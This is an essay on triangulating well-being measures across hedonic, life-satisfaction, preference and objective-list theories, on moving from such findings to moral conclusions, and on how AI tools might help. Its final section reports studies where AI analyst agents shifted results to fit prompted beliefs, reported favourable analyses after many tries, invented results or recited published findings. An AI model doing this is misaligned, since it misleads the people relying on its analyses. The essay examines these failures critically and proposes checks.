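A set of constructs can be revised. In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch observes that philosophers tend to start with a theory and expect measures to follow from it, while social scientists tend to refine their measures without a philosophical foundation. He thinks neither approach solves the problem of matching what we mean by well-being to what we measure, and he recommends a coherentist approach, in which researchers work from theory and evidence together and adjust each to fit the other.

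Evidence can change what researchers count as well-being, as it did with attachment. Alexandrova gives the example of divorce. Researchers who think of it only as a loss will study people's shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while those who have seen that it can also be an opportunity for growth will follow how people cope for much longer.

But evidence can't resolve every conflict. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) distinguishes disagreements caused by limited instruments, which better methods will probably reduce, from disagreements about which property to measure, which will probably last. The conflict over high incomes came mostly from limited instruments, but the one over unemployment probably also reflects a lasting difference between feelings and life evaluations.

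Revising the set of measures can also undermine triangulation. If the council dropped the preference measure because its results kept differing from the others, the remaining measures would all rank B first, but only because the council had removed the one that didn't. The council should revise the set only for reasons that don't depend on which programme ranks first. For example, evidence that recipients misunderstood what therapy involves would be a good reason to change how it measures preferences. The council should then test the new set on fresh data.

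Even careful revision may not produce agreement about what well-being is. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could each make their own theory and measures fit together well and still disagree.

### Different constructs for different decisions

Mitchell and Alexandrova raise a deeper objection to triangulation, which treats its constructs as rival answers to one question. They think "well-being" means different things in different contexts. Happiness is an emotional state and quality of life is broader, so it makes little sense to insist that one is the better construct. On this view, there may be no single property that the four theories disagree about.

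If they are right, a construct can block a verdict in a context where it should not count. Suppose a hospice nurse wants to know whether a new routine is good for her patients. It makes them more comfortable but leaves them slightly less time to finish projects that an objective-list theorist would call achievements. The unanimity rule gives no verdict. The nurse may reasonably reply that when she says a hospice patient is doing well, she means the patient is comfortable.

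Some researchers don't start with a list of constructs. Anthropologists may live among people for months and talk with them to find out what a good life means to them. The construct then comes out of the research, and it may not match any of the council's four.

Mitchell and Alexandrova also want to preserve a variety of measures, because each can reveal something that the others miss. This reason does not support triangulation by the unanimity rule, which uses only what the measures have in common.

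Hersch accepts that for most purposes a definition that suits the context is enough. A health minister may never need to compare health with education, but the people who set a national budget do, and if they care about well-being, they need a way to think about it overall. The council faces the same problem on a small scale. How it describes its decision could determine which programme it chooses, because the natural constructs for employment policy will tend to favour job placement, while those for mental health policy will tend to favour therapy.

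So pluralism still requires value judgements, with a new one for each kind of decision instead of a single one about a standard set of constructs. This makes the constructs fit better, but it also gives people more opportunities to pick the ones that favour the answer they want.

### Reporting what a verdict depends on

If the council can't avoid depending on the choice of constructs, it can at least show how much its verdicts depend on that choice. It could report with each verdict how the result changes when it removes each construct, and which excluded theories would overturn the result if included.

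Removing constructs never changes a unanimous verdict, so it is uninformative there, but it does show why some pairs are unranked. The council has four such pairs, each unranked because of a single measure. A councillor who distrusts the preference data can see that B would win without them. The report could add that the vouchers would beat doing nothing if health counted for less than a quarter of the list.

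The same test is useful when the council averages the scores. With equal weights, B comes first, and it stays first if the council removes any one of life satisfaction, preference or the objective list. If the council removes the hedonic measure instead, A leads by 0.400 to 0.367. B's first place therefore depends on including people's feelings, so a disagreement about how important feelings are can affect which option comes first.

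When all the included theories agree on a verdict, people need to know which theories were excluded. The meditative theory might reverse the verdict that job placement beats doing nothing. So might a view Clark describes, on which the order of good and bad periods matters as well as their total. If the new job ends after a year, it adds some good months to a person's life but also a second fall in well-being.

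The council can also estimate how strongly someone would have to believe an excluded theory to reject the verdict. Suppose job placement has a 0.9 probability of being an improvement on each of the four theories in the set, but only 0.1 if the meditative theory is true. Someone with a credence of q in the meditative theory, who divides the rest among the other four, should give the verdict a probability of

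0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

This is above one half whenever q is below 0.5. A person who gives the meditative theory a one in five chance of being true should still give the verdict a probability of 0.74. Someone who is nearly certain of the theory should reject the verdict, and she would learn this from the report.

Nobody can list every excluded theory as a possible objection, and whoever draws up the list, whether a council or an AI, may overlook some through bias. But the list can be much longer than the set of constructs, because adding a theory to the set can block a verdict for everyone, while supporters of a listed theory only learn that the verdict may not hold for them.

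## From a shared finding about well-being to a moral conclusion

On all four measures, job placement is better for the council's recipients than doing nothing. Even if the trial was excellent and nobody objects to the choice of constructs, it doesn't follow that the council ought to fund job placement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people alongside a strict liberal view that forbids anyone to impose it on them.

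To reach a conclusion about what the council ought to do, we need a longer argument:

1. Job placement makes the recipients better off than doing nothing would.
2. Well-being matters morally, so the council has a reason to make people better off.
3. The recipients' gains outweigh any losses to other people, such as the taxpayers who fund the scheme.
4. The scheme doesn't distribute well-being unfairly.
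5. The scheme violates nobody's rights.
6. No other option does better by the same standards.
7. So the council ought to fund job placement.

Few people would dispute that well-being matters morally. They disagree much more about losses, fairness and rights.

### One set of scores, two rankings

Suppose the council can run job placement in two ways. Version P pays for advanced training for people employers already want to hire. Version Q gives intensive support to people with serious illnesses and few qualifications. Frank is typical of the people P is for, and Ellen of the people Q is for. The table shows their well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. To make the agreement as strong as possible, suppose that all four measures give exactly these scores.

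| | Ellen | Frank | Total | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Version P | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Version Q | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.24 |

Every measure ranks Q as better for Ellen and P as better for Frank, so nobody disagrees about which option is better for each person. A utilitarian adds up the scores and chooses P. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, chooses Q if she adds up the square roots of the scores instead. On her formula, raising Ellen from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising Frank from 4 to 9, and Q also leaves Frank at 5 rather than 4.

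Choosing Q over P gives Ellen three more points and Frank four fewer. Q is therefore better if a point for Ellen counts for more than one and a third times as much as a point for Frank. The council cannot determine whether it does by measuring their well-being.

An egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself, will also prefer Q, because it leaves a gap of one point and P leaves a gap of eight. But her reason differs from the prioritarian's. If the council could close the gap by reducing Frank's score to 1 without helping Ellen, the egalitarian would see something good in that and the prioritarian would not.

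In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen compares utilitarianism with John Rawls's maximin principle, which here ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out something essential by ignoring people's levels of welfare, and that maximin does so by ignoring how much they gain or lose. For instance, maximin ranks an outcome with Ellen at 1.1 and Frank at 1.2 above P, although Frank would lose 7.8 points for Ellen to gain 0.1. Utilitarianism ranks an outcome with Ellen at 0 and Frank at 9.1 above Q, because the total is slightly higher.

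All of these views imply that Q is better than doing nothing, since both people gain and the gap between them shrinks. The views conflict when one person's gain is another's loss, and most policies have losers because somebody has to pay for them.

### Judging outcomes by well-being alone

Utilitarians and prioritarians combine people's well-being differently, but both can accept welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well off the people in it are. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) criticises utilitarianism for judging outcomes by welfare alone, but he does not dispute consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their outcomes.

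Suppose the council has chosen P, and there are two ways to move from P's scores to Q's. The council could tax Frank and spend the money on Ellen, or it could let Ellen torture Frank for her own amusement. Suppose also that either would leave Ellen at 4 and Frank at 5 on every measure, with all later effects included. A welfarist has to say that the two outcomes are equally good. Most people think the torture is far worse, but none of the four measures reflects that difference.

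The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1981) defends welfarism and argues that bans on torture and protections for liberty are persuasive because following them consistently is good for people's welfare in the long run. This is a good reason for real councils to ban torture even when a particular case looks beneficial. But it doesn't help with the example, which already includes the long-run effects. Ng (1990) later applies welfarism only to the moral assessment of consequences and assesses motives separately. He could then condemn Ellen's cruelty, but would still have to rank the two outcomes equally.

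Denying that Ellen is really better off, on the grounds that cruel pleasures don't benefit anyone, can bring a moral opinion into the measurement of well-being. An objective-list theorist might still have good reasons for denying it. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, describe experiments in which people's judgements of how happy someone was depended partly on whether the person was morally good. If the council marked Ellen down because it disapproved of her, its scores would no longer measure only what was good for her.

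Milder conflicts with rights are more likely in practice. The council might match people to better jobs by reading their therapy notes without permission. Someone who believes in a right to medical privacy would object even if every measure of well-being improved. Welfarism also conflicts with the view that wrongdoers sometimes deserve punishment that benefits nobody.

### Railton on interests and rightness

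If naturalist moral realists are right that moral facts are natural facts, we might also learn from evidence how to get from facts about well-being to moral conclusions. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton tries to show how, starting with what is good for a person.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances that explain this choice give Lonnie what Railton calls an objective interest in clear fluids. On his account, something is good for a person, in a non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy one of her objective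 interests.

People can discover their interests by trial and error. Lonnie might drink some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, feel better, and want something similar the next time he is ill abroad, even if he never learns why it works.

Railton then defines moral rightness as what is rational from a social point of view. A practice is right to the extent that it matches what we would rationally approve if we had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He thinks rightness in this sense helps explain social change. When a society discounts a group's interests, discontent can build even if everyone believes the society is just, and this pressures the society to take those interests into account. Railton doesn't think progress is inevitable, and notes that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years.

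Agreement between the measures would help Railton establish what is good for people. Nobody can interview Lonnie-Plus, and giving real people more information may change the desires that researchers want to measure. But Railton expects objective interests to correlate well with physical and psychological well-being, so if job placement leaves people happier, healthier, more satisfied and closer to what they want, it probably serves their objective interests. The measurement argument could apply if the council treated objective interests as the one thing being measured, but the council would then have adopted a theory of well-being close to preference theory.

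The agreement would be much weaker evidence of what is right. Utilitarians and prioritarians can both claim to count Ellen's and Frank's interests equally, since neither group cares which person is which. Railton describes his own theory as maximising, but he accepts that his historical explanations can't distinguish it from similar theories that give some weight to distribution. He also has to compare different people's interests. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers if asked whether it would matter more to them to be one person with a certain interest satisfied or another person with a different interest satisfied.

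Critics object that a historian can explain unrest by saying that rulers ignored people's interests, without adding that this was wrong. Railton replies that being able to restate an explanation in more basic terms doesn't make the original facts unreal. Chemists can explain valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, through atomic physics, and valence still explains how substances combine. *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* questions whether moral facts need to explain events such as social change at all. If they don't, a naturalist can do without Railton's history but then needs another reason to accept his definition of rightness.

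### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, connects well-being and morality more directly. He argues that important human goods satisfy needs such as health, friendship, cooperation, artistic expression and control over one's own life. In moderation these goods support one another, and conditions such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help to hold them together. Boyd defines moral goodness by this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unify it, so a policy is morally good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens those mechanisms. Bishop's network theory applies a similar idea to one person's well-being.

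Boyd compares this to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort can conflict, but a good designer balances them, and better engineering can improve them all at once. He also compares goodness to health. Medical research can show which of two people is healthier, sometimes with surprising results, but in some cases there is no answer. Boyd thinks some moral dilemmas have no answer either.

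Agreement between measures matters more to Boyd than to Railton, because Boyd's theory depends on basic human goods supporting one another. He says moral realism would most plausibly turn out to be false if these goods could not form a strong enough unity. For example, there might be two or more stable ways to organise a society, each neglecting some goods for the sake of others. If very different measures improved together, and researchers had ruled out explanations such as shared questionnaires and temperaments, this would be evidence that the goods support one another. The findings so far are mixed, with measures agreeing more closely about illness than about unemployment. That doesn't refute Boyd, who claims only that the goods support one another in moderation and in a wide variety of circumstances.

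Even if the goods cluster strongly within each person's life, it doesn't follow that Ellen's good supports Frank's. Boyd suggests that egalitarian social relations probably help to unify the goods, which might favour Q. But this is a claim about how societies work, and the council can't test it by measuring the recipients after a year.

Adams (2003) observes in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that Boyd's account is easier to defend if consequentialism is true. Boyd needs the main relations between ethical properties to be causal, and consequentialists already judge actions by what they cause. Someone who thinks torture violates Frank's rights whatever its effects would find the account harder to accept. Boyd presents his theory as a non-utilitarian form of consequentialism. He thinks other moral theories could probably support moral realism too, but leaves it to their defenders to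 show how. A council that relied on his theory would therefore rely on a disputed moral view.

### Moore's open question

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define goodness in natural terms. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But we can sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good, and Moore thought we could ask the same about things with any other natural property. Even if job placement satisfied everyone's objective interests, or promoted all of Boyd's human goods, we could still ask whether it was right.

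Boyd replies that goodness can be a natural property even if no definition follows from the meaning of the word. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Railton accepts that he is reforming our definitions and that nobody can prove a definition. He would judge his definitions by whether they preserve the role of moral words in evaluation and help us build good theories. Someone could still ask whether the things that fit his definitions are really good or right, but the question might trouble us less.

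If a hedonist, a preference theorist and an objective-list theorist all think that a job is good for Ellen, there is less reason to doubt that it is. But their agreement doesn't help us decide what is morally right, because all of their theories are about what is good for a person.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* discusses a more recent objection, by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons. According to Boyd, "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word through the right causal connections. Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet where people use "good" to guide their actions as we do, but a different property regulates their use of it. Boyd's theory seems to imply that they are talking about something else and so don't disagree with us, yet it looks as if they do. The paper answers with an Aristotelian account, on which "good" always means good of some kind, and moral goodness is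 a property of human beings in particular.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends Timothy Williamson's reply to a similar argument by Sharon Street. Even if two communities use "good" for different properties, both may be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. This might save moral realism, but it wouldn't help the council choose between P and Q. If utilitarians and prioritarians were both stating truths about different properties, the council would still have to decide which property to act on.

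### How much moral opinion remains

People can combine any of the four theories of well-being with any of several moral theories. Suppose some people want the largest total well-being, others give priority to the worst off, and others want the largest total that respects everyone's rights. That makes twelve possible positions. If the measures agree on each person's score, it no longer matters which theory of well-being someone holds, and only three distinct positions remain. For P and Q, people then agree on how Ellen and Frank are doing but still disagree about which version to fund.

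A supporter of triangulation might hope that moral theories also agree in practice. Boyd notes that philosophers often suggest the major moral theories imply the same verdict in almost all actual cases. His explanation is that the theories differ in how much weight they place on goods that support one another, so the difference seldom matters much. He also thinks that agreement on all the non-moral facts would remove almost all disagreement about ordinary moral questions. If so, better evidence about well-being could resolve many moral disputes.

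But Boyd doesn't count cases, and moral theories can all imply that cruelty is wrong while having different implications for how to spend a budget. The choice between P and Q is ordinary, and it divides people who agree about all the scores. The council could look for options that every major moral theory supports, but choosing the moral theories would raise the same problem as choosing the constructs. Bronsteen and colleagues find it hard to see how moral theory could entirely avoid appealing to intuitions.

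How much triangulation reduces reliance on moral opinion therefore depends on the policy. If a cheap treatment cures a painful disease and the patients consent to it, almost nobody loses and no rights are at stake. The main value judgement left to dispute is what counts as well-being, and triangulation makes the conclusion depend much less on that judgement. A new road, by contrast, might shorten the journeys of thousands of commuters but require a few families to leave their homes. Even if the measures agreed about how much each person gains or loses, people would still disagree about whether small gains for many can outweigh large losses for a few, and whether the government may force the families out.

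Most public policy is more like the road, because it helps some people and makes others worse off. In a typical case, triangulation can reduce disagreement about what benefits each person, but it barely changes people's opinions about trade-offs, fairness and rights.

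## What an AI could contribute, and where human opinion returns

Triangulation takes a lot of work even when nobody disputes the moral premises. The council had three programmes and four measures, but checking findings about well-being in general would mean comparing thousands of survey questions and running far more analyses than most research teams can manage. An AI could do much of this with little human labour. But it would bring human opinion into every step, because it learned from human writing and would study data made up largely of people's judgements of their own lives.

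When the council sets up its question, an AI could point out people the council had overlooked, but deciding whose well-being counts would still require a moral judgment.

### Proposing constructs

Language models train on philosophical and religious writing from many traditions, so they could suggest constructs that a Western council would miss. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper from universities and AI companies about building AI that helps people flourish, mentions several candidates, including the Islamic ideal of *sa'āda* and the Chinese ideal of the *jūnzǐ*, roughly a person of noble character. An AI could work out which questions would measure each ideal and check whether any existing survey includes them.

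An AI's suggestions would still depend on what people have written and how much of it reached the training data. A theory with a large English literature will come up more easily than one that people mostly pass on in conversation. Different models may also make similar suggestions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways and all knew the textbook dilemmas well. If eight models proposed the same constructs, that would be much weaker evidence than if eight philosophers had arrived at them independently.

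That study was about moral dilemmas. There seems to be no study of which theory of well-being language models favour, or of how prompts and training change this.

People who build tests of AI systems already choose what to measure according to their own values. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores language models on seven dimensions of flourishing with 1,229 questions. Other language models do some of the marking and score each answer on every dimension they rate as relevant, so financial advice also gets a mark for character or meaning. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) starts from a Christian account instead. Christians may have good reason to want such a test, but someone with a different view of the good life couldn't treat a high score as neutral evidence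 that a model is good for people.

*Positive Alignment* also divides the theories differently from the council, into hedonic, conative (based on desires), objective-list and perfectionist (based on virtue and the excellent use of human capacities) families. Life satisfaction belongs to the hedonic family. If the council took one construct from each family, it would add a measure of virtue and drop its separate measure of life satisfaction. The verdict that job placement beats doing nothing would then be unsettled, because nobody measured how the jobs affected people's courage or compassion.

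Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between the four families of theories. They think the parts of a good life interact, so that virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness. This resembles Bishop's positive causal networks, and if this is right, measures of the different parts should often agree. But an AI would still need a way to decide what to do when they disagree, as when a demanding job builds someone's character and makes her miserable. Laukkonen and colleagues would largely let users and communities decide what the AI promotes. They warn that an AI with hidden assumptions about the good life could otherwise become paternalistic. They don't propose here to accept only findings that hold on all four theories, or test how often such findings occur.

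*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and the institutions around them need a richer picture of what people value than their preferences provide. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, but she ranks the options the same way in either case. Researchers can exclude choices made through addiction or ignorance, but they must first decide which influences to exclude. They also need some idea of what matters to decide what to ask, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that it shows in choices such as whether to keep a promise under pressure.

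Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative, "thick models of value", which they acknowledge are mostly theoretical so far. These models would record why people care about things and separate lasting values from passing wants, but people would still decide which values to hold.

A thick model could improve the council's preference measure. Talking therapy scored low on preference, and an AI could ask each recipient whether she misunderstood therapy, feared what her family would think, or cared more about having a job. Only the last is a good reason to count her ranking against therapy. But this would improve only one measure. Edelman and colleagues, in their case against preference models, neither propose nor test a way to check whether measures based on rival theories agree.

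### Matching questions to constructs

Surveys use different words for the same thing, which psychologists call the jangle fallacy, and the same word for different things, which they call the jingle fallacy. The jangle fallacy is more dangerous for triangulation because two questionnaires that measure one construct under two names will tend to agree, and someone may mistake their agreement for a convergent finding.

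A language model can look for both mistakes by turning each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, did this for 4,452 questions from 459 personality scales and used the similarity between scales to predict how strongly people's scores on them correlate. The predicted and actual correlations correlated at 0.92 for material the model had trained on and at 0.63 for new material. This is good enough for a first sorting of a large collection of surveys, though nobody seems to have run the same test on measures of all four constructs of well-being.

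The method predicts only the strength of a correlation. It may predict that "I am often cheerful" and "I am often miserable" are closely related, but the council also needs to know that a high score on the first is good and a high score on the second is bad.

Someone must also decide how similar two scales have to be before they count as measuring one construct. A strict cut-off would let near-duplicates count as separate constructs. Wulff and Mata assumed that personality involves between 5 and 100 constructs. If there are five and each has equally many scales, about one pair of scales in five measures the same construct, so they treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. With a hundred constructs, only one pair in a hundred would match. They call their approach arbitrary but principled, and *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) also describes the cut-off as largely arbitrary.

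It is also unclear what a match in wording shows. *What are we really measuring?* reviews evidence that software can predict much of the pattern in people's questionnaire answers from the wording of the questions alone. If so, some measures of well-being may correlate because they use related words. An AI that matches questions by their wording can't detect this problem.

### Filling gaps in the data

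An AI that learns from life-satisfaction scores or preferences is still learning from human opinions, though each person's opinion is only about her own life. The same is true of mood reports, to a lesser extent.

Few studies measure all four constructs, so researchers may want to use a language model to predict the missing answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. The researchers gave four models facts about each person, such as income, health, education and country, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to some of the people and tested on the rest.

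The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Most also overestimated the benefits of education. The models missed most of the differences between countries too. After adjustment for people's circumstances, other countries actually ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models mostly placed them within half a point of it.

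An experiment with invented facts suggests why. The researchers gave the models fake papers reporting, for example, that people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. They then asked about activities the papers hadn't mentioned, such as keeping a dragon as a pet. Three of the four models shifted their predictions according to how closely the wording resembled each original activity, and the shifts reversed when the papers' findings were reversed. The predictions of the fourth model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, shifted much less.

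When the researchers told Claude, correctly, that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for countries there improved, but its predictions for other regions also changed. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the later published version of the study, concludes that language models are not valid or ethical substitutes for asking people.

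The four models were fairly small, and newer ones may do better, but size alone may not help. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, both small and large, on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. None predicted individual answers better than the best simple method based on demographic facts, and the larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

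No single adjustment can correct all these errors, because they go in different directions. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated differences between groups. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models how people in 90 societies would judge 150 everyday situations. The models severely underestimated the differences between cultures and, for many situations, gave only a weak indication of which societies were more accepting.

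There is less evidence about emotions. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) tested six models on 5,250 emotional events from 15 countries and reported cultural biases in the emotions the models attributed to people. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found that models favour broad emotional categories and often miss finer distinctions. These distinctions matter for triangulation because they can change a result. For example, unemployment looks worse for people's feelings when researchers ask about sadness than when they ask only about happiness.

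Simulated answers can also make measures agree when real people's answers would not. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires about work. For each pair of constructs, it calculated the ratio of the correlations between questions about different constructs to the correlations between questions about the same construct. A ratio of 0.85 or more is a common sign that a questionnaire no longer separates the two constructs, and on average 67% of pairs reached it. Models tended to give an imaginary worker high marks on everything if her description made her sound conscientious.

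An AI could easily do the same with Ruth. Given a description of a cheerful woman, it might predict that she is also satisfied with her life, which would remove the conflict between measures that makes her case hard. The study used work questionnaires, so the rate could differ for well-being, but until someone tests this, a convergent finding should rest on real people's answers for every construct.

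### Running the same analysis on every outcome

Researchers already test one set of predictors against several measures. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compares how 15 childhood and demographic factors relate to Cantril's ladder (the life rating that Gallup also used), life satisfaction and happiness in 22 countries. One estimate for each combination of factor, measure and country would make 990 estimates. An AI could add measures of daily mood, preferences and health, and run the same analysis on all of them. This would remove disagreements that come only from differences in statistical method.

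But a question rarely has only one correct analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and the same six questions. Each agent, a language model that could write and run code, worked alone. On whether trading volume had changed, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this came from whether the agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most a quarter of a point. The subject is far from well-being, but the agents disagreed mainly about which measure to use, and that should worry anyone who hopes AI analysts will settle that choice.

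The disagreement hardly changed when other AI agents reviewed the reports. It shrank greatly after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they copied what those reports did. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had also found and copied each other's work. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore worth little unless researchers can show that they worked separately. Even then, Gao and Xiao found that the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had.

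People can also steer AI analysts towards a result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others told the AI to look for analyses that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, including more than half of those from the two prompts that asked for support. Excluding the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the prompts but didn't remove it.

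In that study, calling the hypothesis plausible made little difference. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could shift agents' results. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that it strengthens that support, then asked all of them for a rigorous analysis of the same survey. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. Agents who believed that social media harms teenagers' mental health likewise reported larger effects than sceptical agents.

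The two studies may have found different results because their agents did different amounts of searching. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The groups' results were almost the same in the first round and moved apart as the search went on.

Across the study's four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of them, and a majority accepted 31. A council that saw only the final report would be unlikely to notice how the agent had chosen it.

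This kind of searching can make a useless programme appear to help on every measure. With one analysis of each of four unrelated measures, the chance of this is one in sixteen, or about 6%. If an AI instead runs two unrelated analyses of each measure and reports the more favourable one, each measure shows a gain three times out of four, so all four do so about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). With five analyses per measure, the figure is about 88%. Real analyses of the same data tend to agree with one another, so the increase would be smaller, but it would still favour whatever verdict the AI was looking for.

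Miao and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses AI agents, which sample and record many reasonable analyses. The m-value is the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, so a low m-value means that the reported result is unusual. The council could ask for a similar check on a whole verdict. If job placement beats doing nothing on all four measures in 900 out of 1,000 sampled analyses, the verdict depends little on the choice of method. If it does so in only 30, the council should ask why it was shown one of those 30.

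Someone still has to say which analyses are reasonable. A fixed list of choices to vary can leave out important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes work by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of 1,120 analytic choices didn't fit the list, and one of the unlisted choices changed a conclusion.

AI agents now seem more reliable at repeating a published analysis than at deciding what to analyse. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible analytic choices, another rejects invalid ones before seeing any results, a third runs the analyses and a fourth checks the work. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten published studies they tried, for tens of dollars each, and ran 1,755 alternative analyses. For one study, 95% of the valid alternatives gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant. Under the council's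 cautious rule, most of those alternatives would count as undetermined.

Agents left to run a whole study alone make more basic mistakes. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents invented their results, and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. In the main study, the auditor's rejection rate ranged from 18% to 48% depending on the model. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they won't remove disagreements between valid methods.

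### Searching for exceptions and reporting them

Once a finding holds on all four measures, an AI could challenge it by looking for groups in which the measures disagree, as they do for German pensioners, or for hybrid theories that would reverse the finding. Nobody seems to have tested how well AI systems do this for findings about well-being.

Some of the exceptions an AI reports will be due to chance, so researchers need to check each one on new data. If the AI tests 1,000 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will report about 50 exceptions that aren't real.

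An AI may also look harder for flaws in a result that seems implausible to it, and its training and instructions affect what seems plausible. In the immigration study, two agents found almost the same small negative effect. The agent with anti-immigration instructions took it as evidence that immigration weakens support for welfare. The one with pro-immigration instructions attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them. An AI that favoured life-satisfaction theory might likewise look for another explanation when a mood score conflicted with that theory. Researchers could guard against this by requiring the same number of attempts to disprove every finding.

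An AI could also show how each verdict changes depending on which constructs are included. Four constructs can form 15 sets, including sets of one, and twelve can form 4,095. A computer can check them all in moments, but a councillor can't read 4,095 results, so someone has to summarise them.

The obvious summary, the share of sets in which each option wins, is misleading. Therapy beats job placement on every measure except preference, so it wins in the seven of the 15 sets (47%) that leave preference out. If the AI adds two more preference measures that favour job placement, there are 63 sets, and therapy wins in the same seven, or 11%. Job placement also wins in seven, up from one. As with majority rule, the extra measures cancel therapy's advantage. Listing the constructs that block each verdict would avoid this problem and be much shorter.

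### A test of whether the findings depend on the model

If triangulation makes an AI less dependent on moral opinion, its convergent findings should stay the same when its training favours a different view of well-being. Nobody appears to have tested this, although the tools exist. A test could go as follows:

1. Researchers list decisions that governments face and draw 50 at random. Each decision compares two options. For each, the researchers collect real data on all four constructs from the same people.
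2. Before anyone analyses the data, they publish the questions, the constructs, the measures and the rule for a verdict. They also publish how many findings would have to change for triangulation to fail the test.
3. They take four language models from different developers and make five versions of each. One stays as it is, and the others get extra training on writing that defends one of the four theories of well-being.
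4. Each of the 20 versions analyses every question on every measure five times, without access to the other versions' work.

That comes to 20,000 analyses. Each analysis cost Miao and colleagues $1.68, so at that rate the total would be about $34,000, plus the cost of the extra training. Collecting the data would cost far more.

The researchers should then repeat the test twice, leaving more choices to the AI each time. In the second round, each version would choose its own measures of the four constructs, and in the third it would also choose the constructs. If the findings stay the same in the first round but change in the third, the training affects which constructs an AI selects and has little effect on how it analyses them. If they already change in the first round, publishing the constructs in advance isn't enough to keep the AI's own views out of the results.

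Two checks would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers could scramble the data so that it contains no real relationship, then repeat the analysis. When Miao and colleagues did this with their immigration data, the two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap between them was smaller. If findings converged on scrambled data, the agreement would likewise have to come from the analysis or from chance. The researchers could also create artificial data with a known effect on every measure, to test whether the models detect real agreement and real conflict.

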